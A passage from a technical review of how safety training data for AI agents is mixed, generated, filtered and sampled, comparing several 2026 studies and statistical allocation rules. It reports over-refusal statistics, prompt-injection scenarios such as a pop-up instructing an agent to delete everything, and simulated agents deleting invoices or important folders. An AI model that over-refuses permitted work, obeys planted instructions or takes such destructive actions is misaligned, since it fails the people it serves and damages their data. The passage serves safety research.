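On these figures the teacher turned away about a quarter of harmless requests, and the released model turns away fewer than a fifth.

The ratio of five harmful tasks to one harmless task could explain the teacher's caution. A model that refused every safety task would pass five-sixths of them, so refusing is usually the right choice when the model can't tell which kind it has been given. However, Reflection reports no run with a different ratio or overall weight, so the changes can't be attributed to either. The removal of easy tasks, the strictness of the judge or the other 95% of the mix could also have contributed.

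The same group shares produced quite different behaviour in a larger model. In earlier iterations, Reflection kept the data and recipe fixed and increased the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, and the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%.

### How the teachers become one model

The merging stage is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's probabilities. The student first imitates examples from both teachers' training sets, along with responses from the teachers themselves. It then attempts tasks, eight times each, in batches of 512. For every token that the student writes, the trainer compares the student's probabilities for the next token, $\pi_S$, with those of a teacher, $\pi_T$:

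$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

The sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary and is zero when student and teacher agree exactly. Training reduces this difference, with no separate reward for safe or successful attempts.

The alignment teacher supervises the student on all safety tasks, and the agentic teacher supervises it on all coding and terminal tasks. Each attempt at a mixed tool-use task has a 60% chance of going to the agentic teacher and a 40% chance of going to the alignment teacher. The 5% weight therefore applies to the alignment teacher's training, and this routing also affects how much of the resulting caution reaches the released model.

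This could matter for "clear unnecessary files". If the request arrives as a terminal task, the student learns from the teacher that didn't receive the dedicated safety training. Reflection tested whether the merged model behaves like one teacher or the other depending on the style of the prompt. It placed hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant loss of reasoning ability. But the models sometimes ignored small changes, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment teacher. An agent might likewise be less careful in a terminal than in a chat, although these tests weren't about dangerous actions.

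### From 4% harmful to 85% harmful

*RUBAS* uses 2,000 harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign scenarios. These shares are almost exactly 85%, 10% and 5%, which suggests that Loye and colleagues chose round percentages first. They included the harmful scenarios to teach safety boundaries and the sensitive ones to cover ambiguous risks. An average batch of 32 has about 27 harmful scenarios, three sensitive ones and one or two benign ones.

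In *RUBAS*, harmful scenarios outnumber the rest by nearly six to one, about the same ratio as among Reflection's safety tasks. But the Beam teacher's mix also included 19 times as many other tasks as safety tasks, while the *RUBAS* mix included no other tasks. If harmful tasks made up 1% of real use, the Beam mix would give each one about four times the weight of any other task, and the *RUBAS* mix about 560 times. The *RUBAS* figure covers only a short round of safety training on models that could already use tools, not all of their training.

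Loye and colleagues tested three models on four safety benchmarks and on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model calls the right functions correctly. The risk score below is the average across the four safety benchmarks, and lower is better.

| Model | Average risk, before → after | Function calling, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7 → 15.9 | 83.7 → 79.5 |
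| Qwen3-14B | 54.8 → 24.8 | 85.3 → 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1 → 28.2 | 68.4 → 71.0 |

A mix with only 5% benign scenarios reduced risk considerably without ruining ordinary tool use. But the function-calling test would miss much over-refusal, because an agent can call ordinary functions correctly and still abandon a legitimate clean-up that looks dangerous.

The results depended heavily on the reward. A simpler rule-based reward, which also distinguished harmful, sensitive and benign tasks, left Qwen3-8B with an average risk of 24.2, compared with 15.9 under Loye and colleagues' own reward. Training GLM-4.7-Flash on the simpler reward reduced its function-calling score to zero, and two more attempts with different random seeds also failed. When Loye and colleagues removed helpfulness from their own reward, Qwen3-8B's function-calling score fell by 2.1 points and its safety improved slightly.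 A developer worried about over-refusal can therefore adjust the reward as well as the number of benign scenarios.

### Refusing and continuing are separate lessons

The label "harmful" can cover situations that call for different responses. If a user asks an agent to steal someone's files, the agent should refuse. If a user asks for an ordinary clean-up and a pop-up contains an instruction to delete everything, the agent should ignore the pop-up and finish the clean-up.

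Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained an agent that operates a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Their supervised stage used 2,199 recordings of ordinary tasks (80.3%), 460 in which the agent avoided a hazard and finished the task (16.8%), and 81 refusals (3.0%). These counts reflect both the mix the researchers wanted and how many recordings passed filtering. The reinforcement-learning stage used 961 ordinary tasks and no safety tasks.

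They measured ordinary ability on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and safety on OS-BLIND, where harmless-looking instructions can lead to harm. The original model, Qwen3.5-9B, completed 41.8% of OSWorld tasks and avoided harm in 5% of OS-BLIND cases. Kang and colleagues then trained it on different mixes for the same number of steps:

| Supervised training data | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND harm avoided |
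|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards avoided | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

The 81 refusals account for most of the safety gain, since leaving them out of the full mix cut avoidance from 66.3% to 13.0%. Replacing the hazard recordings with more refusals brought no further gain and lowered ordinary ability by 6.5 points. This suggests that the mix needs a minimum number of refusals but not a large share of them.

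The comparison favours refusals because OS-BLIND counts harm as avoided whether the agent finishes safely, refuses or fails. It does not separately reward the skill that the agent learns from the hazard recordings. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Differences of a point or two in the table could be noise, but the drop from 66.3% to 13.0% is far too large to be noise.

Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks alone then raised OSWorld completion from 49.7% to 54.2%, while avoidance fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Plaut likewise found that most of a safety gain survived later training for helpfulness. A short final stage may therefore be able to omit safety tasks, but the two-point drop in avoidance is some reason to keep a few in a longer one. Each update in this recipe uses four tasks, so a 3% share would mean about one safety task every eight updates.

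### One mix, different starting points

The right share also depends on the model. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models on Agent-SafetyBench, a test set of about 2,000 tasks in 349 environments. Some tasks are harmful, some are benign, and some can be done either safely or unsafely. If a trainer draws uniformly from such a set, each type of task is sampled in proportion to the number of cases the test designers wrote for it.

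Training made Qwen2.5-7B refuse more often and Phi-4 less often on AgentHarm, which pairs malicious requests with harmless counterparts. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 74% to 87% on harmful requests and from 13% to 15% on benign ones. Phi-4's fell from 94% to 88% on harmful requests and from 43% to 19% on benign ones. A sampling rate that corrects a model that refuses too little could therefore be wrong for one that refuses too much.

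The mix of tasks alone doesn't explain these results, because Agarwal and colleagues also added an explicit safety check, a refusal tool and a judge that compares pairs of attempts. The results still show that a developer should measure the starting model's errors in both directions before copying another recipe's shares.

Training on one group of tasks can also affect a model's behaviour on others. Reflection included tool-use tasks that required the agent to ask a simulated user for missing information, and the model then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. To counter this, Reflection used a reward that penalised needless questions and unwarranted refusals in the tasks that trained helpfulness.

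### Balancing a classifier

A safety classifier can err on both safe and unsafe steps. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained one that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. Their generator produces related recordings in sets of four, one of which is unsafe. In the first, the agent takes an unsafe action. Two more begin the same way, but the agent refuses in one and finds a safe way to continue in the other. The fourth uses the same tools for a harmless purpose, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat a particular tool as a sign of danger.

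For reinforcement learning they give the two groups equal weight, whatever their numbers. If a batch contains $B$ examples, $n_k$ of them in group $k$, each example's advantage is multiplied by

$$c_k = \frac{B}{2n_k}$$

The weights in each group then add up to half the batch size, $n_k c_k = B/2$. With 16 unsafe and 48 safe examples, each unsafe example has a weight of 2 and each safe example has a weight of 2/3. Limits on $c_k$ prevent extreme weights, and a second multiplier gives extra weight to whichever group the classifier currently classifies less accurately.

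Zheng and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones, including one that changes the sampling rate itself:

| Training | Safe cases judged correctly | Unsafe cases judged correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 69.3% | 91.1% | 79.7% |
| Plain GRPO | 75.3% | 88.3% | 81.5% |
| 70% safe examples | 84.5% | 76.2% | 81.4% |
| Fixed weights of 1.5 (safe) and 0.5 (unsafe) | 85.4% | 77.5% | 81.8% |
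| Adaptive weights | 78.4% | 86.4% | 82.2% |

Compared with plain GRPO, raising the share of safe examples to 70% increased the classifier's accuracy on safe cases by 9.2 percentage points and reduced its accuracy on unsafe cases by 12.1 points. Its overall accuracy hardly changed.

Zheng and colleagues report a gap of about eight points between the two groups for each of the last three methods, but the direction differs. The adaptive classifier still raises too many false alarms, while the other two miss too many unsafe steps. Most developers would probably prefer false alarms when a step could erase an archive, and misses when it could at worst misplace a temporary file. The method has an adjustable target for the gap, so a developer could set it by severity instead of aiming for equal accuracy.

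The adaptive weights also helped when the classifier guarded a working agent. On AgentDojo, a prompt injection test, the agent completed 90.7% of its tasks, compared with 85.3% under the classifier trained with plain GRPO, and successful attacks rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. These results are evidence about training a classifier rather than an agent.

### Round numbers in place of allocation rules

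| Recipe and stage | Use | Unit counted | Shares | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, supervised | Training the alignment teacher | Examples | 1.62% safety (0.18% of tokens) | Introduce the desired behaviour before reinforcement learning |
| Reflection, reinforcement learning | Training the alignment teacher | Weight in the mix; tasks within it | 5% safety; five harmful to one harmless | Reduce harmful compliance and over-refusal together |
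| Loye and colleagues | Training the agent | Scenarios | 85% harmful, 10% sensitive, 5% benign | Teach boundaries, cover ambiguous risks, preserve helpfulness |
| Kang and colleagues, supervised | Training the agent | Recorded attempts | 80.3% ordinary, 16.8% hazard avoided, 3.0% refusal | Teach general skill, safe continuation and when to stop |
| Kang and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Training the agent | Tasks | 100% ordinary | Improve task completion |
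| Agarwal and colleagues | Training the agent | Tasks | About 2,000 tasks from an existing benchmark | Teach when to act and when to refuse |
| Zheng and colleagues, generated data | Training a classifier | Recorded attempts per set | 25% unsafe, 75% safe | Contrast safe and unsafe actions in the same context |
| Zheng and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Training a classifier | Weight in the batch | Half safe, half unsafe, then adjusted | Reduce the accuracy gap |

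In stating their purposes, the developers described the behaviour they wanted and did not refer to Neyman allocation, measured frequencies of use or severity weights. They used round ratios, equal counts or weights, and whatever remained after they removed easy or faulty tasks.

A round ratio such as a fixed 5% is defensible as a minimum for safety as a whole, but it guarantees little for any one category of harm. If Reflection's policy had twenty categories of equal size, each would supply about one harmful task per batch of 512. A developer who wants the model to keep improving in every category needs a minimum for each, or at least a count of how many tasks from each produced a learning signal.

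Equal counts make sense for Reflection's five bands of factual questions but less sense for safe and unsafe steps, because a missed catastrophe and a false alarm are seldom equally harmful.

Removing easy tasks serves the same goal as Neyman allocation in training, but it also changes each group's actual share. Suppose safety tasks receive 5% of the places, but only 20% of them produce a training signal, compared with 60% of the other tasks. Safety tasks would then make up about 1.7% of the tasks that produce a signal. A developer can avoid this by setting the share after discarding tasks without a signal.

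One of these recipes, Reflection, does account for frequency of use, but in its selection of ordinary conversations. It started from WildChat, a collection of real user prompts, and allowed at most three identical prompts from any cluster of similar conversations. With a comparable collection of agent tasks, a developer could estimate each group's share of real use and calculate how much extra weight a 5% or 85% training share gives to dangerous ones.

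Reflection also found a relationship that could help to set rates. Reinforcement learning changed a behaviour at a speed roughly proportional to $g\,\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour and $g$ is its reward advantage over the alternatives. For the same $g$, a habit that appears in 1% of attempts changes at about 4% of the speed of one that appears in half of them. The company estimates both quantities from a few dozen scored tasks before training starts. Across 318 runs, a related formula based on how much the rewards vary correlated at 0.79 with later gains in different parts of the reward.

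Reflection used these forecasts to adjust filters and rewards. A developer could also use them to find dangerous habits that training would correct too slowly, and raise the sampling rate for those strata or look for scenarios where the habits appear more often. The forecasts don't measure how much harm a habit would do, so the developer would still have to supply the severity weights.

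## Published methods: generating scenarios for groups with few examples

A higher sampling rate helps only if the stratum has enough scenarios to draw from. If a developer reserves eight places in every batch for a stratum with five scenarios, the agent sees each one 1.6 times per batch on average and may memorise the five answers. Logs of real use seldom contain many more, so developers have language models write the missing scenarios. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SafeAgent* that each generated scenario costs about $0.10 and takes one minute. A skilled annotator needs 0.3 hours, which costs $6 to $7.50 at the wages they quote. Developers can therefore generate many scenarios cheaply, but it is difficult to make them differ from one another and resemble real danger.

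### From an empty cell to a finished trajectory

*AgentDoG* normally draws one category independently from each of three axes, but a developer can also request a combination. If the grid has no scenarios with a corrupted tool result, an unconfirmed action and financial harm, the developer can request those three together. The pipeline then selects whether the agent will handle the danger safely or fail, and draws candidate tools from a library of about 10,000. For this combination, the tools might list cloud folders, check for backups and delete folders.

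A language model acting as the planner first reasons freely about a suitable task and where the risk could enter. It then writes a structured plan that fixes the task, the tools, the order of the calls and the exact step where the risk enters. In this case, a company might ask the agent to "clear unnecessary files" from its cloud storage. The agent lists the folders, checks which have backups and deletes what the company doesn't need. The risk enters at the second call, when the backup checker wrongly reports that a folder of unpaid invoices has a backup.

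Other models then act out the plan. One writes the user's request, which stays harmless because the danger comes from a tool. Another writes the agent's calls, and a third writes the tools' replies, which are ordinary until the backup checker gives a false report. In the unsafe version, the agent deletes the invoices. In the safe version, it notices that the first listing showed no second copy and asks the user about it.

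A rule-based program rejects trajectories with missing turns, unknown tools or arguments it can't parse. A model judge then checks that the danger enters through the planned channel, the agent fails in the planned way, and the planned harm occurs or clearly follows. If the agent asks permission before deleting the invoices, the trajectory doesn't belong in a cell for unconfirmed actions. About 52% of trajectories pass all the checks.

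Even deciding whether a trajectory is safe can be hard. *AgentDoG* also describes a test set of 500 trajectories made in the same way. Four language models from different families judged each trajectory safe or unsafe, and they disagreed on 227 (45%). Two researchers reviewed each disputed case, and a third settled any remaining disagreement. This human review would be impractical for a training set of 100,000 trajectories.

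*AgentDoG* trains a classifier, so its generator can write the agent's part as well. A developer who wants to train an agent has to remove that part and let the agent act for itself. The tools must then respond sensibly to anything the agent does, including actions that are not in the planner's plan.

### Scripted and observed failures

*JANUS* also trains a classifier, but Xiong and colleagues divide the scenario writing among specialised models. A manager assigns one model to write the instruction, another to define the tools and a third to set the criterion for judging the result. If the risk comes from the environment, a fourth specifies how it appears. A simulated agent then attempts the task, and a reviewer checks that the trajectory is consistent and complete and contains the intended risk. If the reviewer finds a fault, the manager passes on the criticism and the models try again,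 up to a limit. Retrying helps with cells that are hard to fill, but it may push scenarios towards the kinds the reviewer tends to accept.

The ablations in *JANUS* (runs that remove or change one component) test the classifier's training and not the data. For example, training without the task of predicting what the agent will do next raised the average success rate of attacks from 7.2% to 14.9%. The ablations don't show whether the specialised writers or the reviewer improve the scenarios.

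*SafeAgent* (Zhou et al., 2025) describes a method for training agents on generated scenarios, called AutoSafe in an earlier version of the paper. The method separates the risk outcome, the trigger (the unsafe action) and the scenario (the instruction and history that lead to that action). A generator receives an outcome, such as data loss, and a group of tools, such as a command line, and writes an instruction. An agent then attempts the task with simulated tools while an evaluator judges each action. The run stops at the first unsafe action, and everything before that action becomes a risk scenario.

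This produces failures that an agent actually made, rather than hypothetical ones from a planner. However, it misses any danger that this particular agent avoids, even if another agent would not avoid it.

The method also generates a safe response to each scenario. The agent proposes an action, the evaluator judges it, and a third model explains what is wrong with any unsafe proposal so that the agent can revise it. Zhou and colleagues trained four models to imitate the actions that passed. Before training, one of the models responded to a request to clean up old cache files with a command to delete several folders, including one under "important_files". After training, it first listed the contents of the temporary folders.

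Zhou and colleagues also varied the model that generated the training data. On 50 test scenarios from their own pipeline, Llama-3.1-8B acted safely in 12% before training. This rose to 62% after training on data from GPT-4o, 60% on data from Claude 3.5 and 76% on data from Qwen-72B. With so few scenarios, the differences among the three generators could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues credit the gains mainly to their division into outcome, trigger and scenario, but the comparison supports the weaker conclusion that the method doesn't depend on one generator. To test the division, they would have to compare these results with those from training on scenarios generated without it.

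### Matched safe and dangerous versions

Generated dangerous scenarios tend to have a recognisable style. Suppose a generator puts the word "confidential" in 90% of its dangerous scenarios and 10% of its harmless ones. If the two kinds are equally common, an agent that becomes cautious whenever it sees the word will choose correctly 90% of the time without understanding any danger. It will also refuse to tidy a folder of confidential drafts even when there are three backups, and will delete an unlabelled folder that has no backup.

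Matched versions remove this shortcut. In *PlanGuard*, Chen and colleagues pair each dangerous task with a base version that differs in one controlled factor, either the instruction or something in the environment. Because both versions share the same style, a cue such as "confidential" gives the right answer only half the time. For the file-clearing agent, a matched pair could have the same request and folder, with a backup in only one version. The agent must be able to find out about the backup, or the two versions will look identical and it can learn only a general level of caution.

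The *PlanGuard* training set has 828 pairs of tasks that differ in the instruction, 746 pairs that differ in the environment and 146 unpaired tasks. About half the tasks are therefore harmless base versions, but 59% of the resulting plans were unsafe. Unless the dangerous tasks produced more plans each, some harmless tasks must have led to unsafe plans too, so a developer should judge what the agent does rather than assume that every attempt at a harmless task is safe.

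*AgentDoG 1.5* trains its classifier on a different kind of matched pair, in which the agent faces the same danger but handles it well in one version and badly in the other. GRPO already provides this contrast whenever rollouts of the same scenario end differently. The pairs in *PlanGuard* show that two similar situations may call for different actions, which GRPO can't show by itself.

For reinforcement learning, *AgentDoG 1.5* groups related tasks in threes: an ordinary task, the same kind of task with a malicious instruction in the environment, and a malicious request from the user. It places them in the same batch or in nearby ones. If $U$ is the score for completing the task and $S$ the score for safety, the rewards are $U$ for the ordinary task, $S$ for the malicious request and

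$$0.25\,US + 0.25\,S + 0.5\,U$$

for the task with the planted instruction. If both scores are either 0 or 1, an agent that refuses everything earns 0, 1 and 0.25, a total of 1.25 out of 3. One that does everything anyone asks earns 1, 0 and 0.5, a total of 1.5. Only an agent that tells the three situations apart can earn 3. The published experiments don't include a run with the triplets broken up, so the benefit of grouping them remains a plausible argument. The formula also favours an agent that finishes the task and causes the harm (0.5) over one that refuses (0.25), which would be a poor choice in a stratum of catastrophes.

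Harmless twins also take up places in a batch. If eight of the 64 places go to high-stakes scenarios and another eight to their twins, 48 remain for everything else. If either member of a pair is in the training set, the developer should keep both out of the test set.

### Filtering changes the shares

Every pipeline discards some of what it generates. For example, *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, another generator of safety scenarios, produced 100 candidates per subcategory and kept 67.

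| Source | Candidates | Kept | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDoG* | – | – | about 52% |
| *AgentDoG 1.5*, safety examples | 32,787 pairs | 28,705 pairs | 88% |
| Kang and colleagues | 914 tasks | 460 recordings | 50% |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | 100 per subcategory | 67 per subcategory | 67% |
| *ToolHazard* | 1,800 | 1,040 | 58% |

These yields measure different things. A trajectory can fail in *AgentDoG* because of a missing turn, whereas Kang and colleagues' filter required an agent to avoid the hazard and finish the task, so it probably removed many of the hazards that agents handle worst.

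An overall yield also hides differences between cells. If a fraction $g_h$ of the candidates belongs to cell $h$, and a fraction $y_h$ of those pass, the cell's share of the finished set is

$$\frac{g_h y_h}{\sum_j g_j y_j}$$

Suppose the developer generates 1,000 candidates in each of three cells, with the yields below. The overall yield is 53%, close to the figure in *AgentDoG*.

| Cell | Yield | Kept | Share of set | Candidates needed for 600 |
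|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction, data leak | 80% | 800 | 50.0% | 750 |
| Ambiguous request, data loss | 60% | 600 | 37.5% | 1,000 |
| Corrupted tool result, data loss | 20% | 200 | 12.5% | 3,000 |

The developer wanted equal shares, but the largest cell ended up with four times as many scenarios as the smallest. To correct this, the developer can estimate each cell's yield $y_h$ from a small trial and generate $m_h/y_h$ candidates to reach a target of $m_h$ scenarios. Reaching 600 scenarios in every cell would take 4,750 candidates in total. The developer could instead cut every cell to the size of the smallest, but this would discard 1,000 of the 1,600 scenarios that passed. A third option is to keep the uneven set and draw from each cell at the intended rate. The agent would then see each scenario in the smallest cell four times as often as each one in the largest.

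*AgentDoG 1.5* mildly rebalances its classifier data by thinning out common categories and keeping rare ones if the evidence for their labels is clear. A later step scores each example by how much it should improve the classifier and keeps about 1,000 of the highest-scoring ones. Ranking all examples on one list can unbalance the categories again, so a developer should check each category's share after the last filter.

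A cell can have the right number of scenarios and still contain many faulty ones. Suppose the judge passes 90% of valid scenarios and 10% of invalid ones. If 80% of a cell's candidates are valid, 97% of those that pass will be valid. If only 20% are valid, the figure falls to 69%. The cells that are hardest to write for therefore get fewer scenarios, and a larger share of them are faulty. Generating more candidates corrects only the shortage.

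The filter may also be biased towards familiar dangers. On *ATBench*, GPT-5.4 could seldom tell when a tool was secretly malicious. Confirming a category is easier than naming it unprompted, but a judge with the same weakness would still tend to reject valid scenarios about malicious tools. A developer can check for this bias by having people review a few dozen discarded scenarios from each cell.

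*AgentDoG 1.5* compares training on filtered and unfiltered data. Its classifier removed examples in which the supposedly safe version didn't handle the danger properly, and the developers trained the same four-billion-parameter agent on each set, mixed with ordinary tool-use data. With filtering, the score for harmful compliance on AgentHarm fell from 31.9% to 20.3%, the success rate of attacks on another benchmark fell from 34.7% to 23.8%, and function-calling accuracy rose from 78.7% to 81.1%. The filtered set was 12% smaller, so more data can't explain the gains. Some of them may come from the agent being more inclined to refuse, since the filter checked for refusals of harmful content and the score on AgentHarm's benign tasks fell from 86.5% to 83.3%.

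### Seven hundred scenarios from seven seeds

A cell with the right number of valid scenarios can still be thin if most of them are variations on a few ideas. Suppose a developer writes seven seed scenarios and has a model produce 100 variations of each. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the agent's results on two scenarios from the same seed, and let each result have variance $\sigma^2$. The sum of $m$ results from one seed then has variance

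$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$$

Independent scenarios would give only $m\sigma^2$. Survey statisticians call the ratio of the two the design effect:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 100 scenarios per seed and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 700 scenarios estimate the agent's failure rate about as precisely as 64 independent ones would. Generating 7,000 scenarios from the same seven seeds would raise this equivalent number only to 69, and no number of scenarios could raise it above 70, the number of seeds divided by the correlation. Generating 700 scenarios as ten variations on each of 70 seeds would raise it to 368.

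The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation. With a correlation of 0.02, the 700 scenarios would be equivalent to 235 independent ones, and with 0.3, to 23. A developer can estimate the correlation by running the agent on a few scenarios from each of many seeds and comparing how much the results vary between seeds with how much they vary within each seed. How much the agent can learn in training depends on how similar the scenarios' gradients are, so the figure of 64 is only a rough indication.

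Published set sizes can overstate variety for the same reason. The 75,180 examples in *JANUS* come from cutting trajectories at several decision points, so many share most of their text. *AgentDoG 1.5* trained its agent on 15,222 tasks, or 5,074 triplets if every task belongs to one. Zhou and colleagues generate several instructions for each combination of tools and outcome, and several trajectories for each instruction.

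Matched pairs are also near-copies, but their similarity makes the effect of the one changed factor easier to see. The difference between two results has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which shrinks as their correlation $\rho$ rises. Near-copies are wasteful when they change names and wording but not the danger or the right response.

### Scenarios the generator won't write

The generating model may refuse to write about the most serious harms. *RUBAS* (Loye et al.) reports that one provider's filters blocked trajectory generation more often. Xiong et al. used a Qwen model with "uncensored" in its name for their simulated agent. They don't explain the choice, but a model that refused dangerous tasks would have produced few unsafe trajectories.

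A refusal leaves a cell one scenario short, as a failed quality check does, but refusals probably become more likely as severity rises. If the developer keeps asking until the cell is full, the model may supply milder scenarios, and a cell labelled "catastrophic" could contain mostly moderate harm. Counting refusals in each cell reveals the shortfall, and grading severity after generation shows whether the scenarios are as serious as intended.

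Accidents should be easier to generate than malicious requests. A scenario about a family's only photographs contains nothing objectionable, since the instruction is ordinary and the severity comes from the missing backup. For malicious requests, the developer may need another model. Zhou and colleagues successfully used Qwen-72B, which suggests that changing generators needn't reduce quality. People can write the few scenarios that no suitable model will produce.

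### Simulated tools

In *AgentDoG*, *JANUS* and *SafeAgent*, language models write the tools' replies, so an agent can practise destructive actions without destroying anything, and adding a tool requires only a description of it. But a model that invents each reply can lose track of the environment's state. For example, it may report that a folder was deleted and later list the folder's contents, which would teach the agent that deletion doesn't matter much.

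The simulator can also make danger too common. Zhou and colleagues give theirs the intended risk outcome along with the agent's action. If that outcome is data loss, the simulator may put something valuable in any folder the agent opens. An agent trained only on such scenarios may learn to expect valuable data in every folder, while most real folders contain nothing of interest.

*AgentDoG 1.5* replaces improvised replies with small Python programs for its reinforcement learning. The pipeline first plans a graph of tool calls, then specifies the files, emails and other resources that each tool may read or change. A language model writes the program, and fixed rules score whether the task is complete. The program stores the state, so a deleted file stays deleted. The simulators cover 323 tools in 16 domains, and 10,000 simulators can run at once in less than 2.5 GB of memory.

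*AgentDoG 1.5* acknowledges that this design gives up some realism. A program that models only what the task requires lacks many features of a real system, such as slow connections, half-finished operations and thousands of irrelevant files. Some of these features affect safety directly. For example, an agent that receives a timeout after a payment has to decide whether to pay again.

### Performance on real cases and separate tests

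Zhou and colleagues tested their four trained models on scenarios from their own pipeline, on scenarios derived from ToolEmu tasks, and on 32 cases from real system interactions. Averaging their results for the four models gives the following safety rates:

| Test | Scenarios | Safe before training | Safe after training | Reduction in unsafe results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the same pipeline | 50 | 18.7% | 67.5% | 60% |
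| Derived from ToolEmu tasks | 50 | 27.0% | 68.5% | 57% |
| Real cases | 32 | 36.0% | 64.9% | 45% |

Much of the benefit carried over to the real cases, although training removed a smaller share of unsafe results there. The safety rates after training were similar on all three tests. All four models faced the same 32 real cases, and each case counts for about three percentage points in one model's result, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The automatic evaluator's verdicts also agreed only moderately with people's (Cohen's kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.63 between people).

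The simulators in *AgentDoG 1.5* had mixed results on benchmarks that its developers took from other researchers. Reinforcement learning alone, starting from Qwen3.5-4B, produced these changes:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harmful compliance | 57.5% | 28.5% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 10.5% | 4.6% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary tasks completed | 77.2% | 80.5% |
| AgentDyn, successful attacks | 12.1% | 7.3% |
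| AgentDyn, ordinary tasks completed | 49.4% | 19.4% |
| Function-calling accuracy | 76.0% | 67.8% |

The agent became safer on every measure here. Its ability to do ordinary work stayed about the same on AgentDojo but fell sharply on AgentDyn, which has longer tasks with more changes of state. Simple simulators may prepare an agent poorly for such tasks. The developers also reported results for the best of several saved versions of the agent, which may somewhat overstate its performance.

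Supervised training on generated examples reduced AgentDyn completion further, to 6.1%. Ordinary tool-use data alone lowered it to 25.0%, so the safety examples account for only part of the loss. On AgentDojo, ordinary data alone lowered completion from 77.2% to 36.1%, and adding the filtered safety examples raised it to 42.5%. A developer who compared the model only before and after safety training would have wrongly attributed the loss from the ordinary data to the safety examples.

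Zhou and colleagues also left some kinds of harm out of training and then tested the models on them. These models scored 28% higher than untrained ones and only 2.3% to 3.6% lower than models trained on every kind. This suggests that caution learned from one kind of harm extends to others, which would help when some cells have no examples. But the training and test scenarios came from the same pipeline, so the models may also have learned to recognise its style. Matched harmless versions of the test scenarios would help to separate the two explanations, because a model that reacts only to style would be just as cautious with those.

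## Experiments comparing allocation rules

A developer with scenarios in every stratum can test the allocation rules instead of relying on their derivations. Researchers have tested rules for measurement, which determine which answers to grade or which tasks to repeat, and rules for training, which determine how much weight or how many rollouts each problem gets. Most of these experiments use mathematics and science questions, and none trains an agent to be safe.

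### Five rules on the same strata

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five allocation rules on one fixed set of strata, to estimate a model's accuracy on 3,000 academic questions after grading only a small sample of its answers. The tested model had nine billion parameters, and the variance estimates came from a two-billion-parameter model in the same family.

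The smaller model first answers every question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum. The others go into four strata of equal size, ordered by semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of the answers are spread. For each stratum $h$, Liu and colleagues then calculate $p_h$, the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one. If the stratum contains $N_h$ questions, its number of graded answers is

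$$n_h \propto N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right)$$

The square root is a proxy for the unknown standard deviation of the larger model's errors. The constant prevents a stratum of unanimous answers from getting almost no sample, but it is always larger than the square root, which can't exceed 0.5. A question in the most uncertain stratum is therefore at most 1.67 times as likely to be sampled as one on which the smaller model always agrees with itself. This makes the rule a cautious mixture of Neyman and proportional allocation.

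Liu and colleagues drew 3,000 samples at each of five sizes. The table gives the mean squared error as a percentage of the error under simple random sampling.

| Rule | 50 answers graded | 800 answers graded | Average of five sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 95.0% | 87.4% | 90.9% |
| Proportional | 92.6% | 93.4% | 91.4% |
| Square-root power | 89.3% | 85.6% | 86.3% |
| Neyman, estimated from the smaller model | 85.7% | 82.5% | 83.7% |
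| Neyman, true standard deviations | 84.3% | 80.7% | 82.8% |

Equal and proportional allocation removed about 9% of the error, and the estimated Neyman rule removed about 16%, close to the ideal. The square-root rule needs no variance estimates, yet it closed more than half of the gap between proportional allocation and the ideal.

The smaller differences may be due to chance. With samples of 100, the estimated rule had an error of 80.7% and the ideal rule 85.7%, although no division of the sample can beat the ideal on average, apart from rounding. By a rough calculation for 3,000 repetitions, chance typically separates two rules by about three points at a single sample size and by a little over one point in the five-size average. Liu and colleagues also tried a constant of 5 instead of 0.75, which makes the rule almost identical to proportional allocation, and its average error was 87.6%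 instead of 91.4%. The estimated Neyman rule's 2.6-point advantage over the square-root rule is therefore uncertain.

Liu and colleagues also adapted an existing method that picks individual questions according to the smaller model's uncertainty. It weights each result by the inverse of its selection probability (importance weighting) to correct for the unequal sampling. The method did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. When the smaller model was confident about a question that was difficult for the larger one, the method rarely picked that question and gave it a very large weight when it did. Stratifying limits this problem because every question in a stratum has the same weight.

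A safety tester could use a cheap agent in the same way if it is unpredictable in the same strata as the expensive one. This may not hold, because a small agent that never finds the photograph folder will look perfectly consistent in a scenario where a more capable agent sometimes deletes it. The questions in this experiment also had clear right answers and fairly common errors, whereas the failures that matter most in safety testing are rare.

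### What small pilots do to Neyman allocation

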